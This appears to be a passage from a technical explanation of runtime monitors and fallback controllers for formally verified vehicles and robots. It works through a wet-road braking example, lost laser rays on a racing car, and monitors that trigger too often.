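These designs work only if the simple controller can still save the system when it takes over. Suppose a car approaches another at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the model assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared, so the car needs a gap of 10 metres. The road is wet, and the brakes achieve only 4. The car begins to brake at a gap of 10.2 metres, which the model permits. A tenth of a second later, the closing speed has dropped by 0.4 metres per second instead of the expected 0.5, and the monitor raises the alarm. The gap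 is now 9.2 metres, but the car needs 11.5 to avoid a collision. It hits the other car at 4.3 metres per second, even though the monitor worked correctly and the car braked throughout.

The monitor could not detect the weak brakes before the car used them. As in the section on fixed-point arithmetic, the remedy is to calculate R for weaker brakes from the start, which also requires a larger gap on dry roads. The alarm is most useful for errors that show up while the car still has room to react.

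Lost laser rays are easier to detect than weak brakes. A wall that was one metre away in the last scan cannot be five metres away a tenth of a second later, so a monitor could flag the reading immediately. But the racing car travels 24 centimetres between scans, and the proofs guarantee only 30 centimetres of clearance from the walls. In the study's model, a car that stops driving its motor at top speed rolls almost 1.5 metres further, so cutting the throttle will not prevent a crash if the rays fail closer than that to a wall straight ahead. The backup would need brakes, which the model doesn't include, or a way to steer without the missing rays.

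A monitor can also raise the alarm too often. On the fastest track used by Bohrer and colleagues, the model check failed so often that the robot would hardly have moved if a backup had stopped it at each failure.
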